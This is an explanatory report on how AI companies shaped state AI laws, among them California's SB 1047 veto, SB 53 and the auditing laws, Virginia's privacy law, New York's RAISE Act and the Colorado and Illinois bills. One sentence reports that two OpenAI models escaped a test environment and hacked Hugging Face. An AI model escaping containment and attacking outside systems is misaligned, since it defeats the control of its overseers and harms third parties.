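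The veto message is closer to this letter than to OpenAI's. Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy", pointed to bills on deepfakes and misinformation, and noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He or his staff may well have had the letter in mind, though the phrase is common and people had been making these arguments all summer. The resemblance is much weaker evidence of influence than the match between Anthropic's letter and the August amendments.

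White and Korte note that some of these Democrats represent districts where AI companies are headquartered. That gives them a reason to listen to the companies, but defending a district's employers is also an ordinary part of a representative's job. The letter would be evidence of capture if companies had prompted or drafted it.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker and a friend of Newsom's, also opposed the bill. According to White and Korte, many people saw her opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who wanted her seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter for it. If they were right, one of the bill's most powerful opponents had a motive unrelated to AI or the industry's money. Pelosi praised Newsom on X less than an hour after the veto.

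The industry had its own ways to reach the governor. Opponents hired well-known lobbying firms, and White and Korte report that some of the firms' principals had ties to Newsom. This fits the earlier report that a16z hired one of his closest advisers. Investors who opposed the bill included Marc Andreessen of a16z, Garry Tan of Y Combinator and Ron Conway, a longtime figure in San Francisco politics. The Los Angeles Times reported that Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall.

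Those donations came three years before SB 1047, so they can't have been payment for this veto, though they may have bought access or goodwill. Conway had also supported Wiener, who still pursued the bill. Neither article reports what any donor or lobbyist said to Newsom about the bill.

### Explanations other than capture

Newsom may simply have believed what he wrote. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he urged governments to adopt technology faster. He traces part of his interest in politics to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in heavy driverless vehicles, and he announced his veto of a second such bill the day before he vetoed SB 1047. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness," he told Benioff on stage.

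Even if Newsom's reasons were sincere, they could reflect what James Kwak calls cultural capture. Newsom built his career in San Francisco during the technology boom, and Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding. He may have absorbed the industry's outlook from friends, or he may have liked business and gadgets from the start and made friends who did too. The veto would be expected in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

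California's budget gave Newsom another reason. The state depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had recently swung it from a large surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that this industry and so many local opponents were fighting. A governor worried about revenue would treat technology companies gently even without lobbying. The public also has an interest in that revenue, which pays for schools and health care, but nobody had shown that SB 1047 would put much of it at risk.

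Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, suggested that Newsom's presidential prospects influenced the veto. For someone considering a run within four to eight years, she said, angering technology donors is "a scary thing". If Newsom was worried about donors' money, the veto would fit the self-interested kind of capture that Stigler described. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a former employee of the bill's author. It also requires Newsom to have been thinking years ahead, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee that autumn and KQED assumed that his own ambitions were on hold.

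Newsom didn't always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed 17 other AI bills, including requirements to disclose information about training data and to watermark AI-generated content, as Friedland (2024) reported. He also signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two technology trade groups. However, these laws dealt with specific problems and required less of the largest AI developers than SB 1047 would have. That pattern suits the companies, but it also matches his stated preference for regulating known risks.

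Newsom vetoes bills often enough that this veto needs no special explanation. In 2025 he signed 794 bills and vetoed 123, or about 13%, according to CALO News. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the veto clearly moved policy in the direction several large companies wanted, and those companies clearly worked for it. But there isn't good evidence that their work changed the result, because Newsom had reasons of his own that might have led him to veto the bill anyway. To show capture, a critic would also have to show that the public needed this bill. Records of Newsom's calls in September, or early drafts of the veto message, would be better evidence of the cause than any list of his friends and donors.

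### The expert working group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts to help develop "common sense guardrails". Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford scientist who had argued against SB 1047 and whose startup had funding from a16z. Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, doubted that the group would produce "anything meaningful". Li replied that it would be odd to write safeguards without experts who build AI, and that the largest companies already had the most influence.

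The group proved Olle wrong, though her doubt was reasonable. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, warned that AI companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps" across threat categories, in a passage that Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted. One of its main recommendations was independent third-party evaluation, which a group serving the industry's interests would be unlikely to propose.

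Wiener put parts of the report into SB 53. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the Senate had already passed an earlier version 37–0, whereas nine senators had voted against the final SB 1047. Wiener told the committee that he had then "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" and amended the bill again, according to a CalMatters transcript. So Newsom's staff helped shape the text before it passed, which Wiener says did not happen in 2024.

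Late amendments to SB 53 removed compulsory audits. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor whatever access it reasonably needed, and let the attorney general see the results. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the amendments of 5 September 2025 dropped this requirement and limited the bill to the state's biggest technology companies. Both companies and the governor's staff had reason to take part in the negotiations, so it is hard to say who got the audits removed. Deference to the governor's own experts does not explain the removal, because they had recommended outside evaluation.

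### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow the practices they describe.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
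| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or other grave harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from listed causes |
| Safety document | Published protocol, with reasonable care that it is adequate | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
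| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No such duty |
| Fines | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |
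| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |
| Keeping the law current | Agency resets computing thresholds | State department recommends changes each year |

The biggest loss in SB 53 is that the state does not judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that a protocol was careless. Under SB 53, a developer can comply with a poor framework, as long as it covers the required subjects and the developer publishes and follows it. Publication still helps, because journalists, customers and rival companies can read the framework and criticise it.

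SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047 on developers that never write a safety protocol. SB 1047 would have fined them only if harm occurred or was threatened, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer without waiting for either. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. SB 53 is much weaker after a disaster, because the maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been at least ten times as large.

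SB 53 also narrowed the duty to report incidents. SB 1047 would have required developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 53, developers generally have to report theft or loss of control only if it causes injury or damage, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This makes the reports less useful as an early warning.

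Several of these differences match requests that Anthropic made unsuccessfully in July 2024. They include the 15-day reporting deadline, the absence of identity checks on cloud customers and the closed list of harms. SB 53's fines also resemble the limited enforcement before harm that Anthropic had proposed. Overall, the new law is closer to Anthropic's letter than the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic had supported. But the working group and the governor's staff also shaped SB 53, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than the August 2024 amendments were.

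### Where the companies stood on SB 53

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53 and cited the lessons of the earlier bill. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. On 11 August 2025, the company's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to let developers comply with state law by following federal or international safety frameworks (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI also warned that large firms could absorb the cost of regulation while "early-stage teams often cannot". That argument became much weaker in September, when the amendments limited the main duties to large companies.

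A news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025) described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta. But in August 2026, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI publicly backed SB 53 and asked California to strengthen it with monitoring and cybersecurity rules for models still in development. By September, Lehane (2026) had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53", which is true only of the period after the bill became law.

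### What the second result says about the first

SB 53 leaves unfixed most of the problems Newsom named when he vetoed SB 1047, though it should have fixed them if they were why he vetoed the bill. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so the small, specialised models that worried him remain outside it. As with SB 1047, its coverage does not depend on whether anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. It does respond to his demands for evidence, through the working group, and for adaptability, through the annual recommendations to update the law.

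The changes reduced developers' costs more than they addressed the objections in the veto message. The new law dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases and the larger fines. This suggests that Newsom cared more about the burden on AI companies than about the message's opening complaint about small models. He could reply that a rough size threshold is good enough for a disclosure law but not for one that can block a product. That position is coherent, though Newsom didn't make that argument in the veto message.

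Newsom signed the narrower law even though OpenAI and Meta had fought it, so he was willing to sign at least some safety laws that large AI companies opposed. The companies may already have won the changes they cared about most, though. Comparing the two decisions can't show that industry pressure caused the veto, because too much else had changed. By September 2025, Newsom had a report from experts he had chosen, his staff had negotiated the text, and a leading developer had endorsed it.

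Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the bill on children's use of AI chatbots that Google and Meta had lobbied on. Wong (2025) reported in *State Yields on AI Laws* that technology companies had threatened to leave California that year, and that activists thought the threats had persuaded some politicians to weaken or drop AI rules.

### The auditing laws of 2026

California bills repeatedly lost their requirements for compulsory audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) says this happened to SB 53, as well as to a law on companion chatbots and a pending bill on bias in health care. As of July 2026, California had enacted no bill requiring independent audits of AI. The committee's staff thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards. They based this on a letter in which CalChamber and other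 trade groups called the existing auditing industry "virtually non-existent".

Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that address this problem. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

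Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. Developers still have some incentive to get an audit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

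Lawmakers weakened SB 813 and AB 1405 before passing them. The June version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems. CalChamber objected that seven people could not have the expertise for so many industries, and the final text has no commission. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors from seeking or taking a job with the company only while the audit is under way, and replaces the second ban with a general rule against conflicts of interest.

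The weaker job rule leaves a revolving door between auditors and the companies they assess. SB 813 also lets those companies pay the auditors, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. Engineers from competing AI companies must sit on the working groups that help the agency set its criteria. The agency will need their knowledge, but they could favour tests that their employers already pass. The groups must also include AI safety experts, which should help.

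Fathom, an advocacy organisation, sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety groups supported it. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills, according to MLex (2026), but trade groups representing a wider range of companies objected. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that BSA opposed both bills, arguing that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own. TechNet, another trade group, had made a similar objection to SB 813 in July.

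OpenAI's endorsement came too late to affect the Legislature. The Assembly had passed SB 813 by 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate had agreed to the changes 37–0 on 30 August. The bill reached Newsom on 8 September, and he signed it the next day, when OpenAI announced its support. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of the California bills it now supported, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that states should act until Congress does, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had asked California to leave frontier safety to the federal government.

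Anthropic's position had also changed. In 2024 it wanted penalties imposed after catastrophes and thought it was too early to say how mandatory testing should work. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory third-party tests and for the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail them, according to an essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This proposal goes further than SB 813. It also goes further than the final SB 1047 by giving outside testers a role before release.

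SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and set binding rules for auditors. The new laws restore much of the rules for auditors, up to three years later, but do not make yearly audits compulsory. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of large frontier developers, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's new requirements apply to the auditors, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements".

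## How AI and privacy bills were copied, delayed and rewritten in other states

State legislators copy text from one another, so a concession that a company wins in one state can spread to others without the company winning it again. In Virginia, Amazon supplied the text of a privacy bill that trade groups then recommended elsewhere. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign an AI safety bill only after legislators promised to replace most of it. In Colorado, legislators postponed an AI law, then repealed it before it took effect. Companies wanted these outcomes in all three states, but the evidence that they wrote the text is strong only for Virginia.

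### Virginia's privacy law and its author

The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021 was the second broad state privacy law, after California's. Reuters reported in *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) that the bill's Senate sponsor, Democrat Dave Marsden, confirmed that Amazon had drafted it. He said he had received the text from Meade Spotts, a lobbyist under contract to Amazon. Marsden had earlier helped pass another Amazon draft, which let small automated vehicles carry packages from delivery trucks to homes.

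The privacy law let companies track people's internet searches to build marketing profiles. It exempted some smart-speaker recordings from consent requirements, which mattered to Amazon because it sells Alexa speakers. It also denied consumers the right to sue over violations, leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general.

Amazon's Virginia bill was based on one from Washington State that large technology companies had backed, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted at the time. Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law* also described the two bills' frameworks as similar, with important differences. Washington's legislators had borrowed from European privacy law. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026) reports that a Microsoft policy director marked up the final draft of Washington's 2019 bill and crossed out sections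 he disliked. That bill failed, but a descendant of it passed in Virginia.

Each house of Virginia's legislature approved its own version of the bill on 5 February, 16 days after it was introduced. A lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center told Reuters that nobody had consulted consumer advocates, who learned of the bill only shortly before it passed. Marsden blamed the advocates. "But there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything," he told Feathers and Ng for *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (2022).

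Marsden took technical questions to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that Amazon had recommended to him as neutral. An Amazon planning document had budgeted $100,000 for the group in 2018. Gray said the Forum worked independently and had more than 200 donors. Amazon had told Marsden that it funded the group, but he still used Gray as his "phone-a-friend" when legislators had questions.

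Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. This increase is weaker evidence than the draft, whose source the bill's author openly named, because Amazon had other business in the state. It was building its second headquarters there, with $750 million in state incentives, and it ran a large cluster of data centres.

### Why legislators accept ready-made bills

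A legislator with little time and few staff saves a lot of work by introducing a bill that is already written. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) tested this idea on bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), extending Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying works as a subsidy to legislators. ALEC brings companies together with mostly Republican state legislators to draft model legislation. Companies paid ALEC $7,000 to $25,000 a year in dues, and legislators paid $50.

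Hertel-Fernandez combined an internal ALEC scorecard of laws enacted in 1995 with a survey of legislators from the same year, covering 49 states. His model predicts that a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy would enact 14 ALEC bills that year, and one whose legislators spent the most, about two. The median state enacted three. States that scored lower on a broader index of legislative resources also tended to enact more ALEC bills.

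The pattern also held among individual legislators. In ten states, legislators with no committee leadership role took about 17% of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more such roles. The effect was large for conservatives and undetectable for the most liberal members. Because committee leaders usually have more staff, this suggests that a shortage of staff leads legislators to copy bills they already agree with.

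Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that these are correlations and that he had no similar organisation on the left or in the labour movement to compare with ALEC. The data are also three decades old and don't cover technology bills. The pattern does fit Virginia, where legislators work part-time. Patrick Hope, a Democratic delegate there, explained in 2013 why even progressives sometimes carried ALEC bills: "we don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know".

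Relying on outsiders for a draft isn't improper in itself. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047 and helped Scott Wiener with it, but their sponsorship was public. Amazon and Microsoft testified openly for the Virginia bill, but the public learned that Amazon had written it from a report in the news outlet Protocol. A legislator who knows that a regulated company wrote a bill can read the exemptions with that in mind.

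### How the Virginia model spread

By April 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* had found 14 states with privacy bills that used the same framework as Virginia's or something weaker. Most had not become law, but trade groups worked to get them passed. Feathers and Ng reviewed records in the 31 states that had considered privacy legislation since 2021 and counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two of their groups.

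In Minnesota, the Internet Association asked legislators to "mirror" Virginia's privacy law. In Hawaii, the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked legislators to kill a bill because it differed too much from Virginia's law. Utah's law began as suggested wording that a lawyer for technology companies in California sent to a state senator. The senator introduced it, and the governor signed a version in March 2022.

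Connecticut took longer to pass a privacy law. Bob Duff, the Senate majority leader, introduced a bill in 2020 that let consumers sue, and found the hearing room full of lobbyists hired to defeat it. The bill failed twice. In 2022 another senator, James Maroney, passed a law similar to Virginia's after negotiating the wording with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition. According to Zeng and colleagues, the coalition reported spending only $4,055.50 on lobbying in Connecticut in 2021 and 2022.

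Zeng and colleagues wrote for Issue One, which campaigns against corporate influence in politics, and they sometimes infer more than their evidence supports. They treat a Microsoft executive's 30-minute presentation to an Alaska committee as the decisive reason a privacy bill failed there, but the bill's failure to advance afterwards doesn't prove that the presentation stopped it. Their case is much stronger in Connecticut, where the bill's author acknowledged the negotiation.

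Companies argue that running a different privacy system in every state is impractical. Amazon told Reuters that it preferred a national law to a "patchwork" and that Virginia's law protected consumers and gave businesses certainty. When Reuters asked which federal privacy bill it had supported, Amazon didn't name one. Morning Consult's *Virginia’s Privacy Bill Could Be the Blueprint* reported the view that the Washington template was easier for businesses to implement than California's rules.

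Differing state laws make compliance harder, which is a reason for states to have the same law, whichever law that is. They could have done this by copying California's, but TechNet, a trade group, urged Vermont not to. Critics such as EFF thought Virginia's law very weak. Marsden answered that "before this, consumers had nothing". If he is right, the law was still better than none, and Virginia fits what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

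Reuters obtained emails between Amazon lobbyists and Washington State legislators that document how the company shaped a 2017 law on biometric data, such as voice recordings and face scans. Legislators put the lobbyists' alternative language into the bill, often word for word. Amazon then predicted in an internal document that the law would have "little, if any" direct impact on the company. Amazon said Reuters had relied on early and incomplete drafts of its documents, but the emails came from public-records requests.

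### New York's RAISE Act

New York has a full-time, well-staffed legislature, and the copying there began with the governor. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, to prevent catastrophes involving the most advanced AI models. The legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

Unlike Newsom, New York's governor can wait until late in the year to request a passed bill, then offer to sign it if legislators promise to change it with a second bill, called a chapter amendment. If they refuse, she can veto the original. Hochul uses this procedure on about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Her use of it on the RAISE Act is therefore not a sign of special treatment for AI companies.

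In December, Hochul sent back a draft that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with wording taken almost verbatim from SB 53, an unusually large change for an amendment. City & State (2025), a New York political magazine, obtained the draft, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same from sources who had read it. The two sides then negotiated for ten days.

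Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. Legislators introduced the agreed changes in January, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, the model for Hochul's draft | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue, with a model over 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
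| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Safety document | Required | Must describe the developer's "approach" | Must describe measures "in detail" |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

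The June text would have covered a startup that had spent $300 million on computing and earned $50 million a year. The amended law, with its new revenue test, does not, however capable the startup's models are. Investors in young AI companies had the most to gain from this change, while Google and Meta are covered under both versions.

The largest loss from New York's RAISE Act was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which California had also dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. Earlier drafts of the act also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the final law has neither.

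Legislators did keep the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and they won a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, funded by the developers themselves. The deadline may also lead to earlier reports in California, which allows 15 days, because a company that has already reported an incident to New York has little reason to withhold it from California.

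### Who asked Hochul for what

NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and Chamber of Progress asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z, also campaigned against the bill. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills such as the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

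The American Prospect reported that Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act leaned towards demands the industry had made since the bill was introduced. It also reported that Tech:NYC, a local trade association, and Ron Conway, the investor who had opposed SB 1047 and had spent months opposing the RAISE Act, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores, whom an industry-backed super PAC had already named as a target, blamed the rewrite on pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

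However, sources told Transformer (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*) that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had been pushing for. The association preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, but Hochul ignored this. If she had simply been following her local technology lobby, she would have kept that wording. She may have been responding to the groups that wanted a veto, or she may have wanted the same law as California for its own sake.

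One of Hochul's two reasons was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as she wrote in the memo accompanying her signature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A ban on "unreasonable risk" is vague, and a developer could reasonably ask how the state would apply it. But cutting the maximum fines by nine-tenths does not address that vagueness.

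Her second reason was uniformity. She said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Companies benefit because they can write one safety framework and publish it in both states.

The benefit to the public is less clear. Large developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so Transformer called a copy in New York largely redundant, except that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. One of its sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill. This criticism applies well to the December draft but less so to the final law, which includes the faster reports and the new office.

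Reporters compared the two texts and showed that Hochul's draft was copied from SB 53, a public California statute that Wiener had negotiated with Newsom's staff and others. There is no comparable evidence that a company wrote the draft. City & State wrote that SB 53 had changed "at the behest of" powerful AI developers, but the public record of those negotiations does not establish this. Still, whoever weakened SB 53 in Sacramento also weakened the RAISE Act, without needing to lobby in Albany.

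### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. Unlike SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, it dealt with discrimination. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Developers of these systems and businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses also had to assess the systems' effects regularly.

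Governor Jared Polis signed the law with public reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. This gave opponents more time to weaken or delay it. Inaction favors a bill's opponents only until it passes, after which they need to win another vote to stop it from taking effect. But few voters will object to a delay, because nobody has yet used the law's protections and would miss them.

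In spring 2025, a bill to narrow and delay Colorado's AI law failed when businesses, consumer groups and officials couldn't agree, and Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the law, blocked a last-minute postponement with a filibuster. In an August special session, legislators again failed to agree on substance and moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. A working group of legislators, officials from the governor's and attorney general's offices and others then tried "to break the logjam" (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

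Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged Colorado's law in court in April 2026, arguing that it violated the company's right to free speech. The US Justice Department asked to join the case, after President Trump criticised the law in an executive order. According to Alston & Bird (2026), Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law until he had finished writing rules for it or the legislature had amended it.

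The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, so the 2024 law will never take effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan's *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* still gave that date on 20 November 2026.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | AI that makes or is a "substantial factor" in important decisions | Automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions |
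| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Required | Dropped |
| Liability between developer and user | Joint and several | According to each one's fault |
| Rules by the attorney general | Optional | Compulsory |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |

This comparison draws on Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Colorado's liability change matters most to developers. Suppose a court awards $1 million for discrimination and finds the developer 20% at fault and another company 80%. Under joint and several liability, the developer might have to pay the whole sum if the other company couldn't pay its share. Under the new rule, the developer would owe only $200,000. It would owe nothing if the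 discrimination arose from a use it had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

Businesses must still tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and people can ask for a human to review a decision that goes against them. But companies no longer have a duty to look for discrimination before it happens. Someone who never learns that a tool scored her unfairly compared with other applicants will find it hard to use a right to complain.

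### The argument over workable rules in Colorado

Businesses said Colorado's 2024 law was vague and expensive, and many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state because of it, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape the legislation. Local technology and business associations opposed the law most strongly, but IBM and Microsoft broadly supported it and asked for narrower provisions.

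The campaign group EPIC said in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature had repealed significant parts of the 2024 law and delayed it again. Consumer groups had complained that the industry described the law inaccurately and had too much influence over the talks.

Industry pressure clearly contributed, but it wasn't the only cause. Polis had doubts from the day he signed, and the federal government had turned against the law. Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 law, was also a lead sponsor of its replacement, which passed 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). He may have accepted a weaker law because he was persuaded that the first one was flawed, or because he thought the alternative was no law at all. The evidence shows that companies lobbied and sued, but not that one of them drafted the replacement, which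 came out of a working group with several kinds of members.

Pressure for delay continued after the replacement passed. In October 2026, Jordan Crenshaw asked Weiser, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to leave at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If Weiser agreed, those duties would start no earlier than late 2027, almost two years after the 2024 law's original date. Crenshaw had also registered as a lobbyist in Virginia in 2021 to support the privacy bill.

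The Chamber has a fair point about timing, because Weiser's final rules will appear only shortly before January and businesses can't comply with rules they haven't seen. He had offered to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw was right that such a promise doesn't bind him. The Chamber also suggested alternatives to a full delay, including phased deadlines that would start with human review. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked Weiser for stronger rules the same day.

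### Illinois and liability for AI catastrophes

In Illinois, Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. The bill would protect developers of frontier models from lawsuits over catastrophes, defined as events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). OpenAI publicly backed the bill in April. Anthropic supported an opposing bill, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

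*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it failed to publish safety and transparency reports. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. If a developer published its reports but skipped a test that most of its rivals ran, and its model then helped someone kill 150 people, the victims' families would have to prove recklessness, which is much harder than proving negligence.

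On these reported terms, the bill would also give a developer more protection in a larger disaster than in a smaller one. If the same mistake killed 50 people, it would fall below the threshold, and the families could still sue for negligence.

One argument for limiting liability is that a developer can't foresee every crime someone might commit with a general-purpose model, and a single judgment for a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. Protection from liability would also give companies a reason to publish safety reports. But publishing a report doesn't make a model safe, and a company protected from negligence suits has less reason to pay for precautions beyond those in its report.

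In 2024 Anthropic wanted developers punished after catastrophes, and SB 3444 would have removed much of that punishment. Anthropic would have had the same protection as OpenAI, so legal exposure doesn't explain its support for a competing bill. It may still have hoped to gain customers or goodwill by looking more careful than OpenAI.

OpenAI has publicly supported SB 3444, but reports describe the company as a backer of the bill, not its author. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish how they meet industry safety standards, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this audit law.

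## Attempts to replace state AI laws with a federal rule

Companies that lose in a state legislature can still lobby Congress, which can override state laws across the country with a single act. This power, called preemption, rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can list the state rules it overrides. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct the federal one.

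### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than federal law does. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their own laws for a time, whether or not federal law puts anything in their place. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report most safety incidents, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. If Congress set a deadline of seven days, the form of preemption would decide which deadline applied:

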